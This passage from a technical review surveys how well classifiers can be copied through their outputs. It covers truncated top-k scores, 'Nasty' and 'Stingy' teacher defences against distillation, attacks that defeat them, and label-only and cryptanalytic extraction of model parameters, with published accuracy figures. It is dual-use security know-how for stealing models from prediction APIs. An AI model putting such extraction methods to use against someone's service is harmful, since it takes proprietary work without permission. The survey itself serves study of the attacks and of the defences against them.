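Filling the hidden classes evenly works surprisingly well at high temperatures. If the copier gives C, D and E 0.017 each and then raises the temperature to 20, the targets are 0.225 for A, 0.214 for B and 0.187 for each of the others. Their total variation distance from the correct targets is 0.012, compared with 0.558 when the hidden classes are set to zero. Raw logits work almost as well. If the copier knows only that A and B have logits of 5 and 4, and makes the extreme guess that C, D and E all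 tie with B, the distance is 0.036. High temperature flattens the differences between hidden classes, so even a poor guess about them causes only a small error, far smaller than setting them to zero does.

In experiments on image classifiers, discarding the shape of the tail did students no visible harm. Tang and colleagues kept the teacher's k highest probabilities and spread the rest evenly over the other classes, with true labels given half the total weight. Their CIFAR-100 student reached 76.17% accuracy with k = 25 and 75.94% with the full distribution. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the student reached 77.85% with k = 500 and 77.49% with the full distribution. The CIFAR-100 difference is within the variation between runs, and they tuned the temperature and the label weight separately for each method. They suggest that most of the tail is noise and that the student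 learns only from the probabilities of a few wrong classes closely related to the right one.

Emphasising the highest scores does not harm a student either. *TopKD* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) enlarges the teacher's highest logits and keeps the rest. One CIFAR-100 student reached 78.18% accuracy with this method, against 73.33% with ordinary distillation, although the method also replaces the KL loss, so the scaling can't account for the whole gain.

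Spreading the leftover probability evenly over the hidden classes works less well for language models than for image classifiers. Anshumann and colleagues found it worse than ignoring the tail, perhaps because most of the roughly 100,000 hidden tokens make no sense in a given sentence. By contrast, Tang and colleagues' best students were trained with only 75 classes hidden on CIFAR-100 and 500 on ImageNet.

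Nie and colleagues show how the zeros affect a language model. They trained copies of a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on encyclopaedia text, using the original model's top 20 scores, and measured each copy in two ways.

| Training signal | KL divergence from teacher (nats) | Same top token as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no teacher | 0.647 | 66.2% |
| Top 20, KL loss on the retained tokens | 1.065 | 80.4% |
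| Top 20, score differences and ranking | 0.296 | 75.1% |
| All logits | 0.148 | 78.1% |

The student trained with the sparse KL loss ended up further from the teacher's distribution than a student trained without the teacher, but its top token matched the teacher's more often than that of the student trained on every logit. This is consistent with the loss's gradients, which distort the tail and inflate the head's probabilities but preserve the ratios between them. The result also limits how far the Stingy Teacher explanation applies, because this student could still distinguish the top token from its rivals.

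The loss in the third row combines score differences, the ranking, and the constraint that hidden tokens score below the retained ones. Using the same 20 scores, it removed more than half of the distance from the teacher. Much of the distance in the second row therefore comes from the loss rather than the missing information. But not every student benefits. When Nie and colleagues distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 0.6-billion-parameter one, no top-k method did better than training without the teacher, though full logits gave a small improvement.

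### What preserved order does and does not convey

A top-k list doesn't show how the hidden classes rank against each other, and most pairs of classes can consist of two hidden ones. In the five-class example with k = 2, the copier knows the order of seven of the ten pairs. With 100 classes and k = 10, it knows the order of 945 of the 4,950 pairs, or 19%, and 900 of those consist of a head class and a hidden one.

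The missing pairs affect how the student arranges classes internally. A classifier's last layer has a vector of weights for each class, and a class scores highly when its vector is close to the network's representation of the image. Tang and colleagues prove that, under ordinary distillation, the best student arranges the wrong classes' vectors in the teacher's order, with the more probable ones closer. Replacing the hidden scores with zeros gives all the hidden classes the same target, which removes their order. If the image shows a cat and k = 2, the student may learn to push "tiger" as far away as "lorry".

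Even a complete ranking of the classes gives little information about their probabilities. Guan and colleagues built a loss from Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of classes that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A student achieves the maximum τ if its logits are any increasing function of the teacher's. Logits of 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0 have the same order as 100, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but the second set gives the first class virtually all the probability. KL divergence is minimised only when the student's logits equal the teacher's plus a constant.

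Such a loose target can still be useful. Its gradient hardly depends on how probable a class is, so the student also learns from improbable classes, which have little effect on KL divergence. Guan and colleagues added it to ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100, and accuracy rose by 0.28 to 3.10 points across five teacher-student pairs with different architectures. However, they present it as a supplement to KL divergence, and their students could rank all 100 classes rather than only the top k.

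The sizes of the gaps between scores seem to carry information that the order lacks. Wang, Niu and colleagues trained students to reproduce the pattern of log-ratios between every pair of classes, up to an overall scale. On six CIFAR-100 pairs, those students scored between 0.7 and 2.2 points higher than students trained with Guan and colleagues' ranking loss. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) found that large and small teachers broadly agree about which classes resemble each other, but that larger ones give the wrong classes less distinct probabilities. Two teachers can therefore rank the classes alike and still give quite different training signals.

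Researchers have disputed how much of distillation's benefit comes from relations between classes. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) reported that students trained without a teacher, on hand-designed soft targets or a model's own predictions, did about as well as distilled ones. Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, objected that label smoothing makes a student less confident, while distillation from a larger teacher almost always made it more confident and more accurate.

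Tang and colleagues built partial teachers to separate the possible benefits. One kept only the probability of the correct class on each image and split the rest evenly among the wrong classes, which removed their order. Another kept typical similarities between classes but not the teacher's confidence about each image.

| Training signal | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 72.51% | 76.34% |
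| Label smoothing | 73.87% | 76.83% |
| Class similarities only | 74.30% | 76.95% |
| Confidence in the correct class only | 75.08% | 77.00% |
| Both | 75.24% | 77.17% |
| Full distillation | 75.94% | 77.49% |

The teacher's confidence in the correct class alone produced three quarters of the gain from full distillation on CIFAR-100 and more than half on ImageNet. When the teacher is right, this confidence is the first number in a list of log-probabilities, so even k = 1 reveals it. That number differs somewhat from the confidence Tang and colleagues used, because they softened the probabilities with the full set of logits. Renormalising the list removes this information at k = 1, where the single score is always 1, and distorts it for larger k.

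How much the order helps a student also depends on how similar the classes are. On synthetic data with 50 unrelated classes, a student trained by Tang and colleagues' confidence-only teacher reached 57.05% accuracy, against 55.97% for one trained on the full distribution. When they made the classes within each group similar to one another, the full distribution did better, with 57.70% against 56.25%. Hiding the order of the wrong classes should therefore hurt a copier most when the classes are closely related, as dog breeds are, and little when they are unrelated.

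## How much accuracy did copies of image classifiers lose?

*Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Nasty Teacher, a retrained classifier that gives misleading scores. Those scores later led researchers to test truncation as a defence.

### The Nasty Teacher

Ma and colleagues started with an ordinary trained classifier and kept it fixed. They then trained a new network with the same architecture to minimise

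CE(true label, nasty) − ω · T² · KL(nasty ‖ ordinary)

The cross-entropy term trains the new network to predict the correct label. The KL divergence is subtracted, so training also makes the network's softened scores as different as possible from the ordinary network's. The correct class must still score highest, so most of the difference is in the scores for the wrong classes. The weight ω on the KL term is between 0.004 and 0.01, small enough that the term doesn't ruin the network's accuracy.

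On CIFAR-100, a nasty ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image classifier) scored 77.42%, and the ordinary one scored 77.44%. Their students fared very differently.

| Student | Labels only | Ordinary teacher | Nasty Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17% | 74.24% | 64.49% |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.12% | 73.11% | 3.45% |
| ResNet-18 | 77.44% | 79.03% | 74.81% |

Random guessing would score 1%. Ma and colleagues suggest that weak students lose more accuracy because they rely more on the teacher. That can't fully explain the results, since ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 are both compact networks, yet one lost about 7 points and the other almost 66.

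The Nasty Teacher's softened scores had several peaks, while the ordinary classifier's had one. For example, it might give high scores to both "bird" and "dog" for the same image. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, found that the scores were sparse, with a few wrong classes scoring almost as high as the correct one and the others almost zero. Yilmaz and Keles (2024), in *Adversarial Sparse Teacher*, measured this on two CIFAR-100 classes using entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. The Nasty Teacher's scores were about as concentrated as an even split among two classes in one case and five in the other. The ordinary classifier's softened scores were as spread out as an even split among almost all 100.

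### Truncating an ordinary classifier

The Stingy Teacher is an ordinary classifier with truncated logits. It loses no accuracy itself, because truncation always keeps the top class. In 2022, Ma and colleagues reported that it reduced the accuracy of copies more than the Nasty Teacher did, even in data-free distillation, where the copier has none of the original training images and must generate its own.

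Yilmaz and Keles repeated the comparison while testing a defence of their own. Their Stingy Teacher kept a fifth of the classes on CIFAR-10 and a tenth on CIFAR-100, so k was 2 and 10. The students had the teacher's training images and the true labels. These are the CIFAR-100 results:

| Teacher | Student | Labels only | Full scores | Top 10 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ShuffleNetV2 | 72.10% | 74.38% | 50.49% |
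| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 78.28% | 79.12% | 55.30% |
| ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | 72.10% | 74.00% | 46.46% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 78.28% | 79.27% | 54.22% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 77.55% | 80.03% | 54.14% |

With truncated scores, the students did between 21.6 and 25.6 points worse than with labels alone. With Nasty Teachers, the same students lost between 1.6 and 7.1 points. The Stingy Teacher's students still learned something about the order of the classes within the list, because they were right more often than a student that knew only which ten classes were listed and picked one at random, which would be right about 10% of the time.

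On CIFAR-10, truncating the teacher's outputs to the top two classes lowered the accuracy of two small ResNet students more than the Nasty Teacher or an early version of Yilmaz and Keles's own defence did. For a plain convolutional student, their defence lowered accuracy more than truncation did.

The training settings gave the labels little weight, so they were unlikely to correct the damage. Yilmaz and Keles set λ, the weight of the teacher's scores, to 0.9, and the temperature, T, to 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. The gradient weights the teacher's term by λT and the label term by 1 − λ. An error relative to the teacher's scores therefore counted 36 times as much as an equal error relative to the label on CIFAR-10, and 180 times as much on CIFAR-100.

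The ordinary teacher's softened scores were also spread so evenly that the 90 hidden CIFAR-100 classes must have held more than 85% of the probability on average. Truncation set the scores for those classes to zero, and the student was trained to match those zeros.

Copies lost much less accuracy when the network itself was trained to give sparse scores. Yilmaz and Keles tried this with a ResNet-18 teacher in an early version of their paper. A ShuffleNetV2 student scored 68.47%, 3.6 points lower than with labels alone, and a ResNet-18 student scored 77.42%, 0.9 points lower. The losses may be smaller because a trained network never gives a class a probability of exactly zero.

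Yilmaz and Keles's own defence, the Adversarial Sparse Teacher, also retrains the network. For each training image, they make a slightly altered copy designed to fool an ordinary classifier. They then train the teacher so that its scores for the original image resemble the top few scores for the altered copy. Their best version was 77.02% accurate, 1.26 points below the ordinary ResNet-18, and lowered the accuracy of an identical student to 44.01%.

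They also varied how many of the altered copy's scores the training target kept. The student's accuracy was 79.05% with all 100 classes, 78.26% with ten, 72.50% with three, 44.01% with two and 75.56% with one. When they gave this part of the loss slightly more weight, accuracy was 54.96% with three classes and 52.46% with two, so the results depend heavily on the settings. But the student did worst with two classes at both weights. This fits the prediction that sparse targets do the most harm when k is a little above 1, although the API in this defence still returns every class.

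### What a copier with labels can lose

Every CIFAR-100 student in Yilmaz and Keles's test did worse with truncated scores than the same network trained without a teacher. The copier had correct labels for all the training images, so it could have ignored the scores and trained a ShuffleNetV2 to 72.10% accuracy instead of 50.49%. It could also have noticed the problem by testing the student on labelled images held out of training.

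Truncation can only deprive such a copier of the benefit of the full scores, which was between 0.8 and 2.5 points in these experiments, because it can't force the copier to use bad targets. The much larger losses occur when a copier applies a standard recipe to incomplete scores and doesn't check the result.

These tests also assume a copier who has all the training images and labels, and who can therefore already train a good classifier and needs the teacher less than most. Jandial and colleagues argue that an attacker could plausibly get the training data, because a vendor might sell it twice, it might leak, or it might closely resemble a public dataset. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that full scores help far more when data is scarce, so truncation could withhold much more help from a copier with few images. Yilmaz and Keles ran tests with small datasets and without labels, but they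 did not include the Stingy Teacher in them.

### Attacks on the Nasty Teacher

The Nasty Teacher soon prompted attacks. In 2021, Kundu, Sun and colleagues introduced the "skeptical student" in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*. They attached an extra classifier after the second of the student's four blocks of layers and trained only that part of the network to imitate the teacher. The student's final classifier learned from the labels. Another extra classifier, after the third block, learned from the student's own final output.

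With a nasty ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-100, an ordinary MobileNetV2 student reached 7.13% accuracy and a skeptical one reached 66.62%. The same network reached 69.24% when trained on labels alone. In four of the five CIFAR-100 pairs that Kundu and colleagues tested, the skeptical student scored 0.2 to 2.9 points below the same network trained without a teacher. Most of its recovery therefore came from limiting the teacher's influence, which a copier could also do by ignoring the teacher's scores. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a skeptical ResNet-18 student reached 65.76%, compared with 63.07% for the same network trained on labels alone. Some of that gain may have come from the student learning from its own output.

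Jandial and colleagues extracted more from the Nasty Teacher's scores with a method called High-Temperature Composition (HTC). HTC softens the scores at a temperature of 50 or more, which raises the scores of the neglected classes and shrinks the false peaks. It then mixes the softened scores with the true label so that the correct class stands out again. The student learns to match this target with its own temperature kept at 1.

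Their other attack trains a series of models with the Nasty Teacher's own loss, each one accurate but as different as possible from the one before. The misleading peaks fall on different classes in different models, so averaging the models' outputs weakens the peaks. On CIFAR-100, the attack brought the KL divergence from the original ResNet-18 teacher down from 14.6 to 5.8.

| Student of a nasty ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 | MobileNetV2 |
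|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.43% | 68.90% |
| Ordinary distillation | 63.67% | 3.15% |
| Skeptical student | 70.00% | 66.89% |
| HTC | 74.04% | 71.01% |
| Series of models | 75.23% | 71.06% |
| Full scores from the unprotected teacher | 74.43% | 72.75% |

Both of Jandial and colleagues' attacks beat training on labels alone, so the copier gained something from the protected model. With HTC, a ShuffleNetV2 student reached 74.17% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without true labels. The comparison with ordinary distillation somewhat favours the attacks, because they searched over several temperatures and weights for the attacks but used fixed settings for distillation, though a real copier could run the same search.

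In 2024, En-Hui Yang and Linfeng Ye published another attack, Markov distillation, which adds a trainable transform that can move probability between classes. They reported that it made Nasty Teachers fully distillable.

Neither Kundu and colleagues nor Jandial and colleagues tested their attacks on truncated scores. Jandial and colleagues considered top-k release as a defence but dismissed it as impractical for the many applications that need a score for every class. The skeptical student should also work on truncated scores, since it limits the influence of any bad teacher. Truncation leaves less information for HTC to use, because a logit of minus infinity stays at minus infinity at any temperature.

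### A stricter test of copying

Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, tested attacks on truncated scores, including HTC and Markov distillation. They also set a stricter standard for a defence than resisting one standard distillation recipe. They count a teacher as distillable for a given student if any distillation method produces a more accurate student than label smoothing does without a teacher, so an undistillable model has to resist every method.

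Label smoothing was the baseline partly because distillation turns into label smoothing as the temperature approaches infinity. A copier who can't do better than label smoothing has no reason to query the teacher, since label smoothing doesn't need one.

Ye and colleagues ran seven distillation methods against a Stingy Teacher that kept 10% of the classes (10 on CIFAR-100, 20 on Tiny-ImageNet and 100 on ImageNet). The table gives the student's accuracy for three of the methods.

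| Dataset | Teacher and student | Label smoothing | Plain distillation | Markov distillation | HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16, VGG11 | 71.94% | 72.09% | 72.01% | 71.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16, ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65% | 72.64% | 72.67% | 71.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, VGG11 | 71.94% | 72.00% | 72.13% | 70.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 78.76% | 78.96% | 79.02% | 78.36% |
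| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 63.56% | 63.96% | 64.12% | 63.49% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61% | 61.23% | 61.36% | 60.22% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 70.89% | 70.74% | 71.02% | 70.91% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 | 70.93% | 71.03% | 71.25% | 70.69% |

The Stingy Teacher failed the test for all eight pairs, because Markov distillation beat label smoothing in every one. Even plain distillation beat it in six. HTC beat it in only one, by 0.02 points. The missing scores may not explain HTC's poor results, because it also failed against Ye and colleagues' Nasty Teachers on CIFAR-100.

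Truncated scores helped copiers a little. The best of seven methods beat the baseline by between 0.02 and 0.75 points, though picking the best result slightly favours the copier. For the first three pairs, the margin was about as large as the variation between runs. The gains on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.56 and 0.75 points, were well outside that variation.

Ye and colleagues didn't train students on the full scores of the same ordinary teachers, so their results don't show how much more the copier would have gained without truncation.

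### Why the damage disappeared

Plain distillation did almost no harm to the student's accuracy in Ye and colleagues' experiments, unlike in Yilmaz and Keles's. Both papers distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, keeping ten classes and giving the teacher's scores a weight of 0.9. Yilmaz and Keles's student, trained at a temperature of 20, scored 54.22%, while Ye and colleagues' student, trained at a temperature of 4, scored 78.96%.

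Temperature is the most likely cause, because the zeros replace far more of the probability when it is high, though other training details may also have differed. Nasty Teachers also did little damage at the lower temperature. In Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, plain distillation from them came within 0.6 points of the baseline for every pair.

The small ResNets on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy even at a temperature of 4. Ye and colleagues' HTC runs on CIFAR-100 softened the truncated scores at a temperature of 20, yet finished at most 1.4 points below the baseline. HTC applies the high temperature only to the teacher's scores and mixes in the label, so the student isn't training on the zeros in the same way.

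### Measuring what the scores can teach

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of existing defences to variation in a teacher's scores between images of the same class. If a teacher gave every picture of a beaver the same distribution, a student would learn no more from it than from a fixed smoothed label for "beaver". They measure this variation by conditional mutual information, which is the average KL divergence between each image's distribution and the mean distribution for its class.

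Suppose a teacher classifies two images of class A. It gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for one image and 0.8, 0 and 0.2 for the other. The mean distribution is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and each image's distribution is 0.139 nats from it, so the measure is 0.139 nats. The measure would be zero if the teacher had given both images the mean distribution.

This value changes with temperature, so a copier can look for the temperature at which the outputs reveal the most. For three CIFAR-100 classes in an ordinary ResNet-50, the value peaked at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a network to classify accurately while keeping the value low across a range of temperatures. With this training, none of the seven methods beat label smoothing in any of the eight pairs, though the best student always came within 0.3 points of label smoothing. The best student's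 accuracy was 0.14 to 0.84 points lower than with truncation.

Truncation doesn't remove the variation between images, because each image still has its own top classes and gaps between them. It can even keep the measure high when the scores are a poor training target. As the temperature rises, full distributions all approach equal probabilities and the measure falls to zero, but truncated ones approach equal probabilities over the retained classes only. Those classes differ from image to image, so the measure stays above zero even at temperatures like the one at which Yilmaz and Keles's students did badly. A high value means the scores contain information about each image, but a student may still fail to learn it with a given loss.

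Knockoff Nets, one of the seven methods, is closer to the situation of a copier without labels because it trains a student on the model's answers to its queries. On CIFAR-100, its students of the Stingy Teacher scored between 63.32% and 72.87%, 3.2 to 8.6 points below label smoothing. Truncation may not have caused that gap, because students scored between 62.29% and 65.20% when the same method used full scores from teachers trained with label smoothing. The truncated teacher's student was more accurate in three of the four pairs and 0.17 points less accurate in the fourth.

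## How well can a classifier be copied from labels alone?

Label-only output, the extreme case of truncation, avoids the harm that a Stingy Teacher can do at high temperatures, because a label is the same target at any temperature. But each answer gives the copier less information, so the copier may need more queries or end up with a worse copy. The copier also cannot use methods that calculate with the scores.

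### Solving for the parameters of a linear classifier

A few dozen probabilities can be enough to copy a simple model exactly, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed. Their simplest target was logistic regression with two classes. This model multiplies each of d input features by a weight and adds a constant β, which gives the gap between the two logits, w·x + β. Softmax turns the gap into a probability for the first class:

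p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

Rearranging gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The copier chose x, and the API returned p, so each response is a linear equation in the d + 1 unknown parameters. Suppose there are two features, and the hidden parameters are w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and β = 0.4. Three queries are enough:

| Query | Probability of A | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
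| (0, 0) | 0.599 | 0.4 | β = 0.4 | A |
| (1, 0) | 0.917 | 2.4 | w₁ + β = 2.4 | A |
| (0, 1) | 0.354 | −0.6 | w₂ + β = −0.6 | B |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives both weights. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy each of their real targets, and the copies gave the same labels as the originals on every input tested.

If the API returns only the last column, the equations become inequalities. The copier learns that β and w₁ + β are positive and that w₂ + β is negative. Infinitely many other classifiers also satisfy these inequalities, including the one with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −3 and β = 1.

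An older attack by Lowd and Meek recovers equations by finding points on the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely and w·x + β = 0. The label changes from A to B somewhere between (0, 0) and (0, 1). Halving that interval ten times locates the change to within a thousandth, at (0, 0.4). A search along the other axis finds a second boundary point at (−0.2, 0). These points give w₂ = −2.5β and w₁ = 5β, and the label at (0, 0) shows that β is positive.

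The copier can now predict every label but still doesn't know β. Parameters ten times as large (20, −10 and 4) give the same labels everywhere, but raise the probability of A at (0, 0) from 0.599 to 0.982. Multiplying the parameters by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, so the copier can't learn the temperature from labels alone.

With labels alone, the copier needs a whole search to get each equation instead of one query. Tramèr and colleagues also tried adaptive retraining, in which the copier trains a model on some labels, sends new queries close to that model's decision boundary, and repeats. With 827 queries on average, the copy matched a two-class target on more than 99% of inputs. The table gives the average number of queries for their main attacks and the cost at 50 cents per thousand queries, Google's minimum price at the time.

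| Target | Queries with probabilities | Queries with labels only | Cost with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 | $1.03 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | $13 |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | $54 |

Copies of multiclass regressions made from labels alone matched their targets on more than 99.9% of inputs. Copies of neural networks made from labels matched on 99.2% of test inputs, while copies made from probabilities matched slightly more often with a twentieth of the queries. For networks, choosing queries near the decision boundary worked little better than choosing them at random.

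Exact copying takes many more queries because each label carries so little information. With two classes, a label carries at most one bit, so q labels can distinguish at most 2^q models. Fixing 41 parameters to 20 binary digits each, or about six decimal places, therefore takes at least 820 labels, however the copier chooses the queries. In contrast, a single probability with 16 significant digits, which Amazon returned in 2016, can carry about 50 bits. Removing the scores therefore adds more queries when the copier wants more precise parameters.

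### Copying image classifiers

A copier who only wants an accurate classifier can train a student on the labels, without needing precise parameters. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested this on classifiers whose training images the copier didn't have. The copier sent photographs from other collections, such as ImageNet, and used the answers to fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet. With full scores and 60,000 queries, a copy of a classifier for 256 kinds of object reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with the original's 78.8%.

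In the truncation test of *Knockoff Nets*, also with 256 classes, copies trained on labels alone reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy of copies trained on full scores. Those trained on the top two scores reached 91%, and those trained on the top five reached 96%. The copier set the hidden scores to zero, as Yilmaz and Keles did, but distilled at a temperature of 1 instead of 20. The loss from using labels alone persisted at every query budget.

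In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) found much larger losses with the same attack. They sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to each of five classifiers.

| Classifier | Classes | Original | Copy from full scores | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
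| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

They attribute the loss to the number of classes, since a label omits more information when there are more classes. That fits the first two rows. But the ten-class classifier's copy lost 17.5 points and the 43-class one's lost less than a point, so something else must matter too. The size of the losses is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, copies made from full scores reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and 70.9% on birds, about 16 to 17 points higher than in this comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

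The choice of queries probably explains some of the variation. Only 1% of the bird classifier's species appear among ImageNet's classes, so most of the copier's photographs show something else. The classifier still has to assign each photograph to one of its 200 species, and the label alone gives little information about why it chose that species over the others. The full scores give the student some information even about species that never come top, while labels alone give it no examples of those species.

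When Jagielski and colleagues used suitable images to copy a classifier, truncation barely reduced the copy's accuracy. Their target was an ImageNet classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They queried it with either 10% or all of the 1.3 million ImageNet training images, and received either all 1,000 scores or only the top five for each image. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the copy's five highest-scoring classes.

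| Student | Images | Human labels | All 1,000 scores | Top 5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 10% | 81.86% | 82.71% | 82.97% |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 10% | 83.50% | 84.81% | 85.00% |
| ResNet-v2-50 | 100% | 92.45% | 93.00% | 93.12% |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 100% | 93.70% | 94.26% | 94.21% |

Hiding 995 scores changed the copy's accuracy by less than 0.3 points, and the copy was still more accurate than one trained on human labels. The experiment didn't include a copier who received only the target's top class. The human labels in the third column differ from the target's top class because they are correct where the target is wrong.

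Unlabelled images can also save more queries than the scores do in some of these comparisons. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, a training method that guesses labels for images the attacker hasn't sent to the model. On CIFAR-10, 250 queries with MixMatch produced an 88.0% accurate copy, while ordinary training reached 86.5% with 4,000 queries. Their attacker received scores, so the saving with labels alone is unknown, but MixMatch was designed to learn from a small number of ordinary labels.

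### Text classifiers and agreement with the original

Krishna and colleagues found that labels were nearly as good as scores for copying text classifiers. Both the originals and the copies were fine-tuned from BERT, a public language model, and the copier built its queries from Wikipedia text. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive (SST2), whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (MNLI), and whether the answer to a question is yes or no (BoolQ).

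| Task | Queries | Original accuracy | Copy from scores | Copy from labels | Agreement, scores | Agreement, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 73.0% |

Krishna and colleagues concluded that hiding the probabilities "is not a viable defense strategy". Their results support this for classifiers with two or three classes. The BoolQ result is weak evidence, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1% and neither copy did much better. On the other two tasks, the probabilities may have added little to the labels because the original models put nearly all the probability on one class, even for scrambled text. In two of the paper's examples, both Wikipedia-based queries, the sentiment classifier gave 98.6% to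 positive and the MNLI classifier gave 99.9% to its top class.

Hiding the scores reduced the copies' agreement with the original classifier by at most 1.3 points, which is less than the disagreement that ordinary training causes. Jagielski and colleagues' copies of a clothing-image classifier matched it on about 93% of test images, but on only 65% to 74% of images altered to fool it.

A copy may not need to match its target closely to be useful in an attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Papernot and colleagues, who trained copies that agreed with their targets on only about 80% of inputs. Inputs designed to fool those copies still fooled the targets with high probability. Jagielski and colleagues list this attack among those that need only labels.

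### Recovering a network's parameters from labels

Since 2024, cryptographers have also recovered the parameters of small networks from labels. Their attacks apply to networks of rectified linear units, which divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function in each. The boundary between two classes is flat within a region and bends where a unit switches on or off.

An attacker who sees raw logits can directly measure how the output's slope changes when a unit switches on or off. If only labels are available, the attacker has to find the decision boundary by line search, follow it to a bend, and work out the boundary's direction on each side. After finding several bends caused by the same unit, the attacker can recover that unit's weights, except for their scale and sign, then determine the sign and move on to the next layer.

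The first label-only attack on such networks, in 2024, took exponential time. Researchers presented a polynomial-time version at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, but on trained networks they tested the last step with access to the network's internal values, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the whole attack from labels alone in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They found the signs by comparing directions already measured at the bends, which needs no further queries.

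The target networks classified handwritten digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, for a total of at most 96 hidden units. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs, though that doesn't show how well they would agree on real images. The attack also assumes that the copier knows the architecture and can send arbitrary real numbers as input. An API that accepts only ordinary image files wouldn't allow such inputs.

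A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so an attacker has fewer parameters to find. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, but not its remaining layers. Those two layers contain 2,550 weights, and recovering them took about 2.1 billion label queries, 13 times as many as an earlier attack that used raw outputs. At 50 cents per thousand, the queries would cost about a million dollars.

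Chen and colleagues attacked a fully connected digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 units each. They recovered the weights of the first two layers and of 26 units in the third, apart from their signs. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second about 1.8 billion. The networks in *Knockoff Nets* have millions of parameters, and no published label-only attack has recovered the weights of a network close to that size.

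Units that are active for almost every input are especially hard to recover from labels because they rarely produce a bend. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that finding such a bend becomes exponentially harder with depth, so a single such unit can stop the attack. The paper proposes recovering the unit's weights from their effects on later layers, and Ito and colleagues use this technique in their full attack.

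Some networks are hard to copy even from full logits. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs. Copying one exactly takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with its width, because the copier has to find those inputs by trial and error.

### What more queries can't recover

A label shows which side of a decision boundary an input falls on. With enough queries, a copier can therefore in principle learn anything that affects where the boundaries lie. No number of queries will reveal properties that don't affect the boundaries.

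Labels alone don't determine a model's confidence. Ito and colleagues note that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes a label, so a label-only copy can match every answer and still be far more or less confident than the original. An attacker may want to use the copy to find out whether a particular record was in the original's training data. Jagielski and colleagues note that such attacks work better when the copy reproduces the original's confidence.

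Removing the scores also disables Tramèr and colleagues' attack on decision trees, which classify an input by testing its features in sequence. Each path through the tree ends at a leaf with a class and a confidence score, and the attack uses both to identify the leaf. It then changes one feature at a time to find other leaves. The attack copied a tree for judging loan applications, which had 26 leaves and two classes, with 1,150 queries. With labels alone, the 26 leaves would give only two different outputs, so the attacker would miss most moves between leaves. Tramèr and colleagues didn't test any label-only attack on trees, though they expected retraining to work poorly.

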